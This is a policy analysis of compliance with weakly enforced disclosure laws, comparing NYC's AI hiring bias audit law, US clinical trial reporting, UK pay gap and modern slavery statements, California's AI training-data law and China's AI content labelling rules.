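Outside scrutiny is the best-supported influence on decisions inside a company. The supporting evidence comes from the facilities that Short and Toffel studied, the 14 pulp mills, and the randomised experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat. However, outsiders have to examine the company's conduct. The judges in Edelman's account were also outsiders, but they made symbolic compliance more rewarding by accepting policies without checking them.

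There is also fairly good evidence that the cost of complying affects whether companies follow a rule, mostly from research on pollution, where plants took up measures that turned out to save them money. It also matters who in the company bears that cost. If a safety test delays a release by a month, the product team misses its target, but any fine for skipping the test comes out of the company's general funds. The manager who has to approve the test may therefore see it as a bad deal even if it is worthwhile for the company.

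The evidence on the authority of compliance staff comes mainly from interviews, and it is hard to separate cause from effect. Companies that care about privacy may both give their privacy officers power and build better products. A regulator could at least check whether staff have authority. A developer could show which releases its safety staff had delayed and what happened when they disagreed with the product team. Job titles and positions on the organisation chart are much weaker evidence, since the companies Edelman studied had those too.

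Tying compliance to pay and product decisions plausibly helps, but this idea has the weakest direct support. Waldman's study of engineers shows that a privacy policy can achieve little when product teams decide without the privacy staff, but he did not compare them with similar teams that needed approval. The closest evidence on pay comes from Gujarat, where auditors seem to have reported more accurately when their earnings depended on accuracy. But those auditors were outside contractors with one measurable task. A manager whose bonus depended on the number of completed safety tests might order shorter tests.

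## Why do some rarely enforced disclosure laws reach nearly full compliance and others almost none?

Differences inside companies help explain why one firm obeys a law that another ignores, but not why almost every firm obeys one weakly enforced law while few seem to obey another. In the first year of British gender pay gap reporting, every employer that the regulator believed to be covered published its figures, and nobody paid a fine. Researchers who checked 391 employers for the bias audits that New York City's Local Law 144 requires found only 18. Both laws tell firms exactly which numbers to put on a website, so the amount of detail can't explain the difference.

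### What a New York bias audit calculates

Under Local Law 144, the auditor of an employer's hiring software calculates a selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and combinations such as Black women. The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants whom the software advances. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest group rate to get its "impact ratio". *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply and the software advances 50 men and 40 women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the impact ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. If the software scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median.

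US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer whose software has a ratio of 0.3 complies with the city's law by publishing that number, though the employer may be breaking other laws.

The calculation is precise, but it often rests on poor data. In 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. If the sex of x applicants is unknown, the true selection rate for women lies between

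(women selected) ÷ (women applying + x)

and

(women selected + x) ÷ (women applying + x)

If the example also included 50 applicants of unknown sex, the impact ratio could be anything from 0.53 to 1.2, with the men's rate held at 0.5. The low end assumes that all 50 were women whom the software rejected, which makes the women's rate 40 ÷ 150, or 0.27. The high end assumes that all 50 were women whom it advanced, which makes the rate 90 ÷ 150, or 0.6. Where audits disclosed how much data was missing, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the impact ratios could fall below 0.8 under this kind of extreme assumption. The figure was 28% if the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones.

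Some audits had no connection to real applicants. The law permits "test data" when an employer has too little real data, and at least one audit used scores from a random number generator. Random scores don't depend on an applicant's group, so the impact ratios will be near 1 however biased the software is, and an employer that posts such an audit complies only symbolically.

### How many New York employers comply?

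For *Null Compliance*, students searched in October and November 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found 18 audits and 13 notices telling applicants about the software. Only 11 employers had posted both. The students did not apply for jobs, so they would have missed any notice that employers send only to applicants.

Of the 391 employers checked, 18 posted an audit. That is 5%, but the compliance rate could be higher because the law may not have applied to many of them. Nobody outside the companies knows how many used covered software. The compliance rate would be 46% if a tenth of them did (about 39 employers) and 9% if half did.

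The researchers also wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such software elsewhere but had stopped using it for jobs in New York. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also reports that the law led some employers to avoid the tools, even though the city had not enforced it. Some audits are therefore missing because employers chose not to use the software. It is unclear whether applicants benefited, because the law does not require employers to measure the bias of the people who replace the software.

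By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found 44 audit reports after hundreds of hours of searching. These covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. More than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report, though some of it may fall outside the law. Companies seem to have found the yearly requirement even harder to keep up. The team could find 2024 follow-ups to only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

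### Why an employer might hide its audit

Because a posted audit can help people sue for discrimination, an employer with a bad result may find it cheaper to risk the city's penalty. Suppose an employer's audit shows an impact ratio of 0.7, and keeping it private carries a 1% chance of a $100,000 penalty, for an expected cost of $1,000. If posting the audit raises the chance of a $1 million lawsuit by two percentage points, it has an expected cost of $20,000. With these invented numbers, the city would have to raise the chance of a penalty above 20% to make posting cheaper. An employer with a ratio of 0.95 faces much less legal risk from posting.

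Some evidence suggests that employers reason like this. In a companion study to *Null Compliance*, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of covered software and then declined to post it. Auditors also said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have impact ratios below 0.8, yet only nine of the 386 ratios in the posted audits were that low. One employer took down an audit that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, although it may have stopped using the software.

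The larger collection, by Gerchick and colleagues, weakens this argument somewhat. In 53% of its audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8, so fear of lawsuits does not stop every employer from publishing unfavourable results.

### How New York City enforced the law

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints to enforce the law, but job applicants can rarely tell whether an employer's software is covered. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the department's head told the City Council that the department had received few complaints, had no expertise in AI or discrimination, and had received no new resources for the law. She promised an "education-first approach".

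A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller suggested another reason for the lack of complaints. Auditors called the city's 311 hotline to complain about hiring software, and 75% of their calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). An operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer.

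The department had also reviewed 32 companies, all known to have published an audit, and found one breach. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible breaches, in areas such as the quality of the audits and the independence of the auditors. These may involve fewer than 17 companies, since one company can have several. The city was therefore missing problems among the employers that had made the most visible effort, and the review did not cover those that posted no audit.

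*Null Compliance* interpreted the law as giving the department no power to investigate without a complaint. The Comptroller concluded that the department could do so but rarely did. If the Comptroller is right, the city's inaction was mostly a choice about how to use its resources.

Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Their firm sells bias audits, so it benefits if employers expect stricter enforcement. But they also report that the department refused to study why complaints were so rare, set up a process to look for breaches beyond complaints, or fully investigate the possible breaches the Comptroller had found. The department, which had hardly looked for non-compliance, said there was no evidence that it was widespread.

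The city's approach changed in 2026 under a new mayor and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a bigger budget, more staff, a new research and analytics division and an early focus that includes algorithmic decision-making. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that in the autumn Levine set out an AI strategy that emphasised enforcing existing laws. The City Council has also ordered a study of how automated hiring tools affect employees.

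These changes make a first fine under Local Law 144 more likely, but the department has many other priorities, including hidden fees and hard-to-cancel subscriptions. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published in 2025, and the Comptroller found that such actions had been rare.

### Clinical trials: large fines that nobody pays

American law requires sponsors of many clinical trials to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public website, within a year of a trial's primary completion date. Foley & Lardner's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026) notes that the duty applies even if the results are bad or the product never reaches the market. Congress passed the law in 2007, and detailed rules took effect in January 2017.

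As with hiring software, the first problem is working out who is covered. ClinicalTrials.gov listed more than 500,000 studies in July 2024, but *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* explains that most of them fall outside the law, including early-stage drug trials and studies that only observe patients. Unlike New York's employers, sponsors must register covered trials, and the entries contain enough information for outsiders to estimate fairly well which results are due.

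In *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020), DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre identified 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had reported 41% of them on time and 64% in total. Companies were more likely to comply than universities and hospitals, and sponsors with many trials did much better than those with few. A large drug company can employ staff mainly to file results, while a doctor who runs one trial has to learn the system for a single report. Some of the non-compliance may therefore come from lack of practice more than from a wish to hide bad results.

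More recently, a review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforces the law, found that nearly 30% of trials highly likely to be covered had no reported results. The figure comes from Hawaii Medical Journal's *FDA Warns Drugmakers Over Missing Clinical Trial Results*, which gets the date of the agency's letters slightly wrong, so it deserves some caution. It also can't be used to judge whether compliance has improved since 2020, because the two analyses may have counted different trials.

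The maximum penalty is $15,107 a day, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Sends Notices to More Than 2,200 Sponsors*, which is far larger than New York's. Daily penalties start only if a sponsor fails to correct the problem within 30 days of a formal notice, but a sponsor that ignored a notice for a year could owe more than $5 million.

In practice, sponsors have faced almost no risk of being penalized. In July 2026, FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page on notices and penalties listed eight recipients of formal notices, the earliest dated April 2021, and no fines. According to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*, campaigners petitioned the agency to start imposing fines, and it refused but agreed to publish its preliminary warnings.

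On 30 March 2026 the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. It called these letters "an extra step" before it considers further action, according to BioSpace's *FDA asks 2,200 drug developers to make trial results public*. The agency already had the information to send such letters years earlier.

### Two British laws

Since 2018, British private employers with at least 250 employees have had to publish six sets of pay figures, including the mean and median gap between men's and women's hourly pay. They post the figures on their own websites and on a government site where anyone can look up an employer. Most public bodies of that size have similar duties.

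The regulations set no fine. The Equality and Human Rights Commission would have to investigate an employer and take it to court. The employer would risk a fine only if it disobeyed the resulting order, much as under South Korea's AI Basic Act.

About 10,000 employers reported by the first deadline in April 2018. The Commission then wrote to roughly 1,500 that seemed to have missed it, and threatened court action. By August it had announced that every employer it believed to be covered had reported. That 100% rate is based on the Commission's own list, which may have missed some employers, and it doesn't mean all the figures were correct. In 2017 the Financial Times found that about one in 20 early filers had submitted statistically improbable numbers.

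The law also seems to have narrowed the gender pay gap, although it doesn't require employers to do so. Jack Blundell's *Wage responses to gender pay gap reporting requirements* (2021) compared employers above the 250-employee threshold with smaller ones. The gap at the covered employers narrowed by 1.6 percentage points relative to the others, mainly because men's pay fell in comparison.

Compliance with the Modern Slavery Act 2015 has been lower, although its requirements are easier to meet. Companies with a turnover of at least £36 million that do business in the UK must publish a yearly statement on what they have done to keep slavery out of their operations and supply chains. The Act lists suggested topics, but companies do not have to cover them, and a company may lawfully state that it has done nothing. The government can ask a court to order a company to publish.

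An independent review of the Act by Field, Miller and Butler-Sloss (2019) cited an estimate that about 40% of covered companies were not complying at all. The government had never sought a court order. It also had no definitive list of covered companies, though the Home Office had written to about 17,000 businesses in 2018 to remind them of the duty. The government opened a central register in 2021, but companies do not have to use it.

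### California's training-data law

California's AB 2013 has no list of the firms it covers, and those firms have a strong reason to disclose little. Since January 2026, developers of generative AI systems offered to Californians have had to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. The law lists twelve topics, including the sources or owners of the data, whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information, and whether the developer bought or licensed the data.

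AB 2013 specifies no penalty, but California could probably enforce it through the state's unfair competition law, which allows up to $2,500 per violation. A copyright claim can cost far more. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works. A developer that named a pirated library in its summary could therefore avoid a small penalty but expose itself to a much larger copyright claim. Disclosing details about personal data could similarly help people bring privacy claims.

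A vague summary partly protects a developer from lawsuits. Plaintiffs can use the court process to demand details of its data, but they first need enough evidence to bring a plausible case, and a detailed public summary might supply it. A developer that writes only "publicly available internet data, some of it copyrighted" tells potential plaintiffs very little, and can argue that it has provided the high-level summary the law requires.

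The developer xAI raised different objections in a federal lawsuit filed in December 2025. It argued that AB 2013 would force it to reveal trade secrets to competitors, compel it to speak in violation of the First Amendment, and leave it guessing what counted as a sufficient summary. In March 2026 a judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. A wish to protect trade secrets and a fear of copyright claims would both lead to a vague summary, so readers can't tell from the text which one motivated the developer.

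### Comparing the five laws

The compliance rates are less comparable than they look, because each has a different denominator.

| Law | Compliance found | Out of what | Record of sanctions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK gender pay gap reporting | 100% in the first year, after reminders | Employers the regulator believed to be covered | No fines in the first year |
| US clinical trial reporting | 41% on time, 64% at all | 4,209 trials with results due | Eight notices and no fines listed by July 2026 |
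| UK Modern Slavery Act | About 60% | An estimate of covered companies | No court orders by 2019 |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | 5% posted an audit | 391 employers, whether or not covered | Few actions |
| California, AB 2013 | Unknown | No official list of covered developers | No penalty of its own |

Six features could plausibly explain the differences. The entries below are rough judgements.

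| Feature | Pay gap | Clinical trials | Modern slavery | Local Law 144 | AB 2013 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regulator can list who is covered | Mostly | Mostly | Partly | No | Partly |
| One deadline for everyone | Yes, within each sector | No | No | No | Only at the start |
| Public register | Yes | Yes | Optional since 2021 | No | No |
| Easy to compare firms | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |
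| Cost of preparing the disclosure | Low | Moderate | Low | Moderate | Low if vague |
| Disclosure creates liability | Little | Some | Some | Much | Much |

Disclosure laws that are easy to follow don't always reach near-full compliance. A company can meet the Modern Slavery Act's minimum with a short statement, yet many published nothing. A public register is not enough either, since sponsors failed to report results for about a third of the clinical trials that DeVito and colleagues examined. Those researchers could use the register to see which results were missing, but the FDA did little with the same information. Britain's pay regulator, by contrast, contacted late employers within months.

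The single deadline probably made this easier. British newspapers could compare thousands of employers in the same week, and any that hadn't published figures stood out. Clinical trials finish on different days, so results become overdue throughout the year and no single day attracts news coverage. As with the publicity about unsafe American workplaces, the effect depends largely on whether anyone who notices can put pressure on the firm.

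Liability could explain why compliance appears so low in New York, but Local Law 144 also lacks a list of covered employers, a common deadline and a register. Five laws are too few to separate the effects of six features that tend to occur together. The five are also well-known laws that people chose to study, and they differ in many ways that the table leaves out, such as firm size and how much the public cares about the subject. Such a small comparison can still rule out simple claims. For example, the clinical trial law shows that a high maximum penalty does not guarantee compliance.

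Changes within a single law are more informative because most of these other factors stay the same. In March 2020, days before the yearly deadlines, the British government suspended enforcement of pay gap reporting because of the pandemic, and far fewer employers reported that year. The pandemic also disrupted the offices that prepare the figures, so the suspension doesn't explain the whole drop. But the drop still suggests that the register and public attention were not enough by themselves. Employers apparently also cared whether the regulator would follow up, even though it had never fined anyone.

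New York could run a similar test without raising its penalties. *Null Compliance* recommends a central public collection of audits, as do Gerchick and colleagues. That would make audits easier to find, but a missing audit still wouldn't show whether the employer had broken the law. The city could fix this by requiring every large employer to file either an audit or a signed statement that it uses no covered software. An employer that filed neither would be in breach, and the department could write to it the next day, as the British regulator did. False statements would still be hard to detect, but an employer would have to lie in writing instead of staying silent.

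## How do Chinese platforms respond to detailed rules with small fines?

Chinese regulators can respond to a breach much more forcefully than Britain's pay regulator, which used letters and threats of court action. China's AI rules set small fines or none, but the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, can also delay a product's launch, suspend its features or have app stores remove it.

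### The rules and their fines

Four sets of rules cover most consumer AI services in China.

| Rules | In force since | Examples of duties | Penalty in the text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | Let users turn off personalised recommendations; file details of the algorithm with the regulator | Warning and correction order, then suspension of updates and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan |
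| Synthetic media ("deep synthesis") | January 2023 | Check users' real identities; label content that could mislead the public | No fine of its own; regulators can suspend updates, new registrations or other services |
| Generative AI | August 2023 | Use lawful training data; pass a security assessment | No fine of its own; warning and correction order, then suspension |
| AI content labels | September 2025 | Add visible labels and metadata; check uploads for them | None of its own |

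Only the oldest rules, in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), set their own fine. It ranges from about $1,400 to $14,300 at the early 2026 exchange rate, and regulators can impose it only if the company refuses to correct the problem or the circumstances are "grave". These rules also require a platform that discovers unlabelled synthetic content to label it before it spreads further, so the fine may apply to some missing AI labels.

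The draft rules on generative AI included a fine of up to 100,000 yuan, but the final version dropped it, according to the Library of Congress (2023). The final *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (AGORA, 2023) refer to penalties in other laws, including those on cybersecurity and personal information. If those laws don't cover the breach, regulators can suspend the service.

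One of these other laws, the Cybersecurity Law, became harsher when amendments took effect on 1 January 2026. The maximum fine for an ordinary network operator that neglects its security duties rose from 100,000 to 2 million yuan, according to Library of Congress' *China* (2026). For operators of critical infrastructure, it rose from 1 million to 10 million yuan. These maximums apply only to failures with grave consequences, such as a large data leak. Regulators can now also fine a company up to 50,000 yuan for a failure that has harmed nobody, whereas before they could only issue a warning, according to the law firm Fangda Partners (2025).

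It is unclear how much these increases matter for AI labels, because they concern network security, which a missing label doesn't obviously threaten. Fangda Partners also describe fines of up to 10 million yuan for companies that keep publishing illegal content after a warning. These fines could apply to a deceptive AI video if the content itself is illegal. But 10 million yuan is about $1.4 million, a small sum for a company as large as ByteDance, which owns TikTok and its Chinese version, Douyin.

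The label rules are also less detailed for platforms than for AI providers. The mandatory national standard specifies how a provider must label an image its AI generates. A platform that receives the image must detect whether AI made it, but the standard sets no minimum accuracy for this, according to *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026) by the Oxford China Policy Lab (OCPL). OCPL calls the regulator's separate guidance on detection vague and notes that it isn't binding. The platform's duty is therefore closer to a broad standard than a detailed rule.

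### What stands behind the small fines

An AI provider usually first deals with the regulator before it has any users. According to OCPL, providers of public generative AI services must complete a filing before launch. The label rules require them to include material in that filing on how they will label content. The algorithm rules, by contrast, let a company file its details up to 10 working days after it starts a service.

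Delay can cost much more than a fine. Suppose a company expects a new service to earn 500,000 yuan a day, and an incomplete filing delays its launch by 30 days. The company loses 15 million yuan, or 150 times the largest fine in the algorithm rules. The company needs the regulator's approval to start earning money from the service, so the regulator doesn't have to detect a breach or prove anything in court.

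App stores add a second check. AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) requires them to ask whether an app offers generative AI and, if so, to look at its labelling material. Under the earlier synthetic media rules, stores must also refuse, suspend or remove services that break the rules. The CAC can therefore reach thousands of small developers through a few stores. Both checks mostly cover what a company plans to do, so a developer can file a good labelling plan and neglect it six months later. OCPL also reports that provincial offices differ in how rigorously they assess services.

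Once a service is running, regulators can summon the company's managers and tell them what to fix, often without fining anyone. Companies have reason to take these meetings seriously because Chinese regulators have occasionally imposed very large penalties under other laws. In 2021, the competition regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) for stopping merchants from selling on rival platforms. The fine was 4% of Alibaba's 2019 domestic sales and 182,000 times the maximum under the algorithm rules.

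The ride-hailing company Didi fared worse. Days after Didi listed in New York in 2021, the CAC opened a security review, stopped it from registering new users and ordered app stores to remove its app. A year later the CAC fined it about 8 billion yuan under the laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. The generative AI rules refer to those laws, and the personal information law allows fines of up to 5% of annual turnover.

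Such cases give a company a reason to add labels only if it thinks that labelling affects its risk. Suppose an AI company believes that ignoring the label rules would raise its yearly chance of an 8-billion-yuan fine by one in 10,000. Ignoring them would then add 800,000 yuan to its expected yearly penalty, which is eight times the largest fine in the algorithm rules. If the company believes that such cases depend entirely on politics, ignoring the label rules adds nothing to its expected penalty from them.

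The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang gives some reason to think politics matters a lot. In *High Wire* (2024), she describes Chinese platform regulation as alternating between long periods of leniency and sudden crackdowns. Agencies hold back while the leadership wants growth. When the leadership signals that it wants control, agencies rush to act and often go too far. The resulting economic damage leads the government to relax again. Zhang has also argued that China's AI regulation is more lenient than it looks, because the government wants domestic companies to compete with American ones. The amended Cybersecurity Law is consistent with this, since it raised fines but also committed the state to supporting AI research.

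If Zhang is right, Chinese companies watch the leadership's current priorities more closely than the size of the fines. They may then follow a rule with almost no penalty while the leadership cares about it, and neglect a rule with a larger penalty that the leadership is not focused on.

### Loot boxes: odds that players have to hunt for

Chinese video games provide some of the best independent evidence on what this kind of pressure achieves. Many games sell "loot boxes", virtual packs with random contents. Since May 2017, China has required companies to publish the odds of winning each reward. Companies can publish them in the game or on its official website, and the rule doesn't specify the notice's exact location or size.

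In *Gaming the system*, Xiao, Henderson and colleagues (2021) checked the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in China in June 2020 for loot boxes. They played each game for up to 40 minutes and, if no loot box appeared, searched online for videos or screenshots of one. They found loot boxes in 91 games and looked for the odds of one box in each.

| Result | Games | Share of the 91 |
| --- | --- | --- |
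| Published the odds somewhere | 87 | 95.6% |
| Published them reasonably prominently in at least one place | 17 | 18.7% |
| Showed them automatically on the purchase page | 5 | 5.5% |

"Reasonably prominent" was an easy standard to meet. A notice passed if it appeared automatically or if a player could find it by looking for the Chinese word for "probabilities" on the purchase page or the website's homepage. Most in-game notices were behind a small symbol, such as a question mark. In one game, players had to get the odds from a customer service bot, which gave them when asked in English but not in reply to the Chinese word. Most website notices were in a list of news posts, where newer posts gradually pushed them out of sight.

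Almost all of this was legal. The companies met the rule's one precise requirement, publishing the odds, but used the freedom it left them to make the odds hard to find, which is a mild form of creative compliance. However, the true compliance rate was below 95.6%, because some games published odds that didn't add up to 100%. Xiao and colleagues had no access to the games' code, so they couldn't check whether the other odds were true.

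They also couldn't tell how much of the disclosure was due to Chinese law, because Apple has required it in its app store worldwide since December 2017. But some of the notices were older than Apple's requirement, and some cited Chinese law. Xiao and Henderson (2022), in *What are the odds?*, also found that companies complied less with Western industry self-regulation than with the Chinese law. Since Apple's rule applies in both China and the West, the Chinese law probably made a difference.

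The AI label standard leaves less room for hiding required information, because a provider that hid its label the way game companies hid their odds would break the rule.

### Limits on gaming time

A rule is harder to follow when a company has to control its users as well as its own product. In November 2019 China limited players under 18 to 1.5 hours of online games a day, or three hours on public holidays, and banned them from playing between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. Game companies had to find out which players were minors and stop them from playing outside these limits.

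In *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming*, Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of the limits with data from Unity, whose software many developers use to build games. The data covered 7 billion hours of play in China in the 11 weeks before the limits and the 11 weeks after. They counted a player as heavy in any week with more than four hours of play a day on six days.

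The share of heavy players rose slightly, from 0.77% to 0.88%. The limits probably didn't cause the increase, because heavy play rose more over the same weeks in several other countries, including Belgium and Poland. Researchers also found no fall in 2021, when China cut the limit to one hour on Fridays, weekends and public holidays.

Zendle and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that the policy didn't work. But their data didn't include players' ages, so they couldn't measure minors' play separately. Tencent, China's largest games company, reported that minors accounted for only 6.4% of playtime on its games in September 2020. Suppose minors made up 6% of the players in the Unity data and were as likely as adults to play heavily. If the limits had stopped every minor from playing heavily, the overall share of heavy players would have fallen only from 0.77% to 0.72%. An ordinary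 change in how much adults play could hide a drop that small.

Tencent's figure dates from after the limits began, so minors may have played more before. But even if they had made up 20% of players, fully effective limits would have cut the share only to 0.62%. Zendle and colleagues had decided in advance to treat a change as important only if it at least doubled or halved the odds of heavy play. On these assumptions, no effect on minors could have been large enough to meet that threshold.

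The data also came mostly from small developers, while large companies such as Tencent said they were complying. Minors may have moved from large games that enforced the limits to small ones that didn't, or borrowed an adult's account. The study is therefore weak evidence that the limits failed, but it draws attention to the thousands of small companies that regulators would struggle to check.

### How much AI content carries a label?

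Large companies responded quickly when the label rules took effect in September 2025. Weibo, a social network, added a button for reporting unlabelled AI posts, and Tencent's chatbot Yuanbao began adding both visible labels and metadata, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that day. A year later, Beijing's internet regulator said 68 large companies in the city had adopted both kinds of label. It counted 597 billion items labelled when AI generated them and more than 800 million labelled during distribution, according to MLex's *Douyin, Weibo among 68 Chinese tech companies adopting dual AI labels* (2026).

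The first number is about 750 times the second, probably because people never post most of what AI generates for them, such as chatbot answers. So the 597 billion is a poor measure of what viewers see. Neither number measures the share of AI content that has a label, because nobody knows how much went unlabelled.

The CAC's enforcement figures have the same problem. Li (2026), in *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin*, reports that platforms removed 543,000 pieces of unlabelled AI content in February 2026, in the first major action the CAC disclosed under the rules. In March the CAC reported that six platforms had removed 37,000 videos in a month and added labels to more than 600,000, but MLex's *China's platforms purge 37,000 noncompliant clips in content labeling crackdown* (2026) shows that this drive also covered staged marketing and fictional stories. By May, Yicai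 Global (2026) put the total since January at 520,000 short videos removed and 68,000 accounts penalised, but this total also covered fake and misleading videos in general.

Removals can rise while compliance improves. Suppose users post 1 million unlabelled AI videos in one month, and platforms find and remove 10% of them. The next month users post 500,000, but platforms search harder and remove 40%. Removals double from 100,000 to 200,000, although the number of violations has halved. Removals can also fall while violations grow, if platforms search less.

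Independent checks have been small. In February 2026, after the CAC's first drive, a researcher for the newsletter ChinaTalk found many unlabelled AI videos on the social network Rednote (Xiaohongshu). The OCPL report still found many on Rednote and WeChat in early June, after another campaign had begun. Neither check used a random sample, so they can't give a compliance rate. Researchers could find many unlabelled videos even if compliance were high. Chinese users upload more than 130 million videos a day. If AI made a tenth of them and 99% of those had labels, there would still be more than 130,000 new unlabelled AI videos every day.

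In April 2026, almost eight months after the rules took effect, the CAC found that ByteDance's video editor Jianying, its app Maoxiang and its image and video generator Jimeng AI had not properly implemented the label requirements. It ordered them to comply, according to Invezz's *China flags ByteDance platforms over AI content labelling violations* (2026). ByteDance has plenty of engineers and strong reasons to avoid trouble with the regulator, so it was probably able to comply and aware of the rules.

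Money may be part of the explanation. The rules allow a provider to leave off the visible label at a user's request if it explains the user's duties and keeps a record for at least six months, but the metadata must stay. OCPL found that Jimeng AI watermarks free users' output but not paying users' output. Charging for unmarked output gives the company a reason to make the label annoying and users a reason to get rid of it. It isn't clear whether the CAC objected to this practice or to something else.

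Later in the process, the labels depend on people who often don't want them. Taking a screenshot strips an image's metadata, and sellers on the shopping site Taobao offer to remove watermarks. When labels are missing, platforms have to rely on human reviewers and AI-detection software. OCPL cites commercial detectors that scored 91% on images made entirely by AI but only 55% when AI had edited part of a real image.

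Detectors also mislabel human work as AI-generated. Artists on Chinese platforms complain about this, and some livestream themselves drawing to prove that they made their work. Pressure from the regulator could make this worse. If a platform expects trouble for missing an AI video but none for mislabelling a human one, it will set its software to label anything doubtful.

Some platforms go further than the regulator asks. Rednote handled more than a million cases of AI misconduct between January and April 2026, including over 800,000 accounts run by AI. OCPL attributes this to Rednote's business, which relies on users believing they are talking to other people. *Xiaohongshu to Limit Reach of Unlabeled AI Posts After Seedance 2.0 Backlash* (Dou, 2026) reports that Rednote also announced limits on the reach of unlabelled AI posts after users complained about realistic videos made with a new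 ByteDance model. Platforms that earn more from traffic than from users' trust may have less reason to act.

### Campaigns and the months between them

The CAC relies heavily on campaign enforcement, which means short, intense drives against one kind of breach, followed by quieter periods. In May 2026 it began a nationwide campaign on short videos. Platforms had until the end of the month to require labelling before a user can publish a video, and until December to clean up unlabelled videos, according to MLex (2026). The CAC threatened to penalise and publicly name platforms that failed to comply.

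Benjamin van Rooij, a legal scholar, studied similar drives in China against pollution and illegal land use. He found that they could quickly increase enforcement and compliance, partly because pressure from the central government overcame local officials' reluctance to punish local firms. The gains often didn't last once that pressure ended, unless routine enforcement had also improved.

Campaigns can still make sense for a regulator with few staff. Suppose a platform saves 20,000 yuan a day by not reviewing uploads. The expected cost of skipping review is 50,000 yuan a day during a two-month campaign and 2,000 yuan a day in the other ten months. The platform will review uploads for two months and then stop. If the regulator spread the same pressure evenly over the year, the expected cost would be 10,000 yuan a day, and the platform would never review uploads.

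The effect can last longer if platforms can comply by making a one-time change. Once a platform has built a compulsory labelling step into its upload page, removing it would take effort and attract attention. The step required by the May campaign may therefore remain after the campaign ends, even if the extra human reviewers don't, though users can still label their content falsely.

Heavy pressure can also make a regulator's information less reliable. China tightened its limits on sulphur dioxide emissions from coal plants in 2014. Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018), in *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China*, compared the emissions that monitors in the plants' chimneys reported to the government with satellite measurements of sulphur dioxide above the plants. Reported emissions fell after the change, but in the regions with the strictest new limits,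 the satellite measurements didn't show a matching fall.

This doesn't prove that plants there falsified their data. A satellite measures all the sulphur dioxide in the air over an area, including pollution from other sources, while a monitor measures only what leaves one chimney. But the two measures differed in the places where plants had the most to gain from false reports. The CAC's label figures depend on platforms in a similar way, and there is no independent measure of unlabelled videos comparable to the satellite data. The closest equivalent would be for outsiders to post their own AI videos and count how many are labelled.

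Public complaints can keep up some pressure when no campaign is under way. In *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* (2024), Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues ran a nationwide experiment on Chinese firms whose own monitors showed they had broken pollution limits. Volunteers complained about some randomly chosen firms publicly on Weibo and about others privately. Public complaints to the regulator cut violations substantially, and by more than private ones did. When the researchers added likes and reposts to a complaint, the regulator put more effort into addressing it.

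In the United States, publicity about unsafe workplaces seemed to work through unions. In the Chinese experiment, publicity worked at least partly through officials, who apparently didn't want others to see them ignoring a problem. By this logic, Weibo's button for reporting unlabelled AI content may achieve less than a public post would, because only the platform sees the report. Officials may also respond less to complaints about AI videos than to complaints about pollution, which has been a political priority for years.

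### Do the formal penalties matter?

The regulator can delay a launch or remove an app, and this informal power may make formal penalties unimportant. The evidence for this is strongest for large companies and for duties where the regulator can easily check compliance. Most top-grossing games published their odds, and dozens of major companies adopted AI labels within a year, although the rules carry small fines or none.

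But ByteDance neglected labels on three services at once despite regulators' informal power. Regulators can't summon anyone until they notice a problem, and they have many other things to watch. A company may also reasonably expect only an order to fix its first mistake. Until that order comes, it can keep whatever it saves or earns by not labelling, much as it could under South Korea's law.

The other reading is that this kind of power produces visible compliance that fades between campaigns. There is good evidence of visible compliance, since companies added labels while many unlabelled videos kept circulating, but little evidence that compliance with AI labelling rules fades. ChinaTalk and OCPL both ran their checks soon after a campaign had started or ended, so their results show that the campaigns missed a lot, not that compliance later declined. To measure a decline, researchers would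 have to sample uploads regularly before, during and after a campaign. They have a chance to do this with the current one, because its deadline is December 2026.

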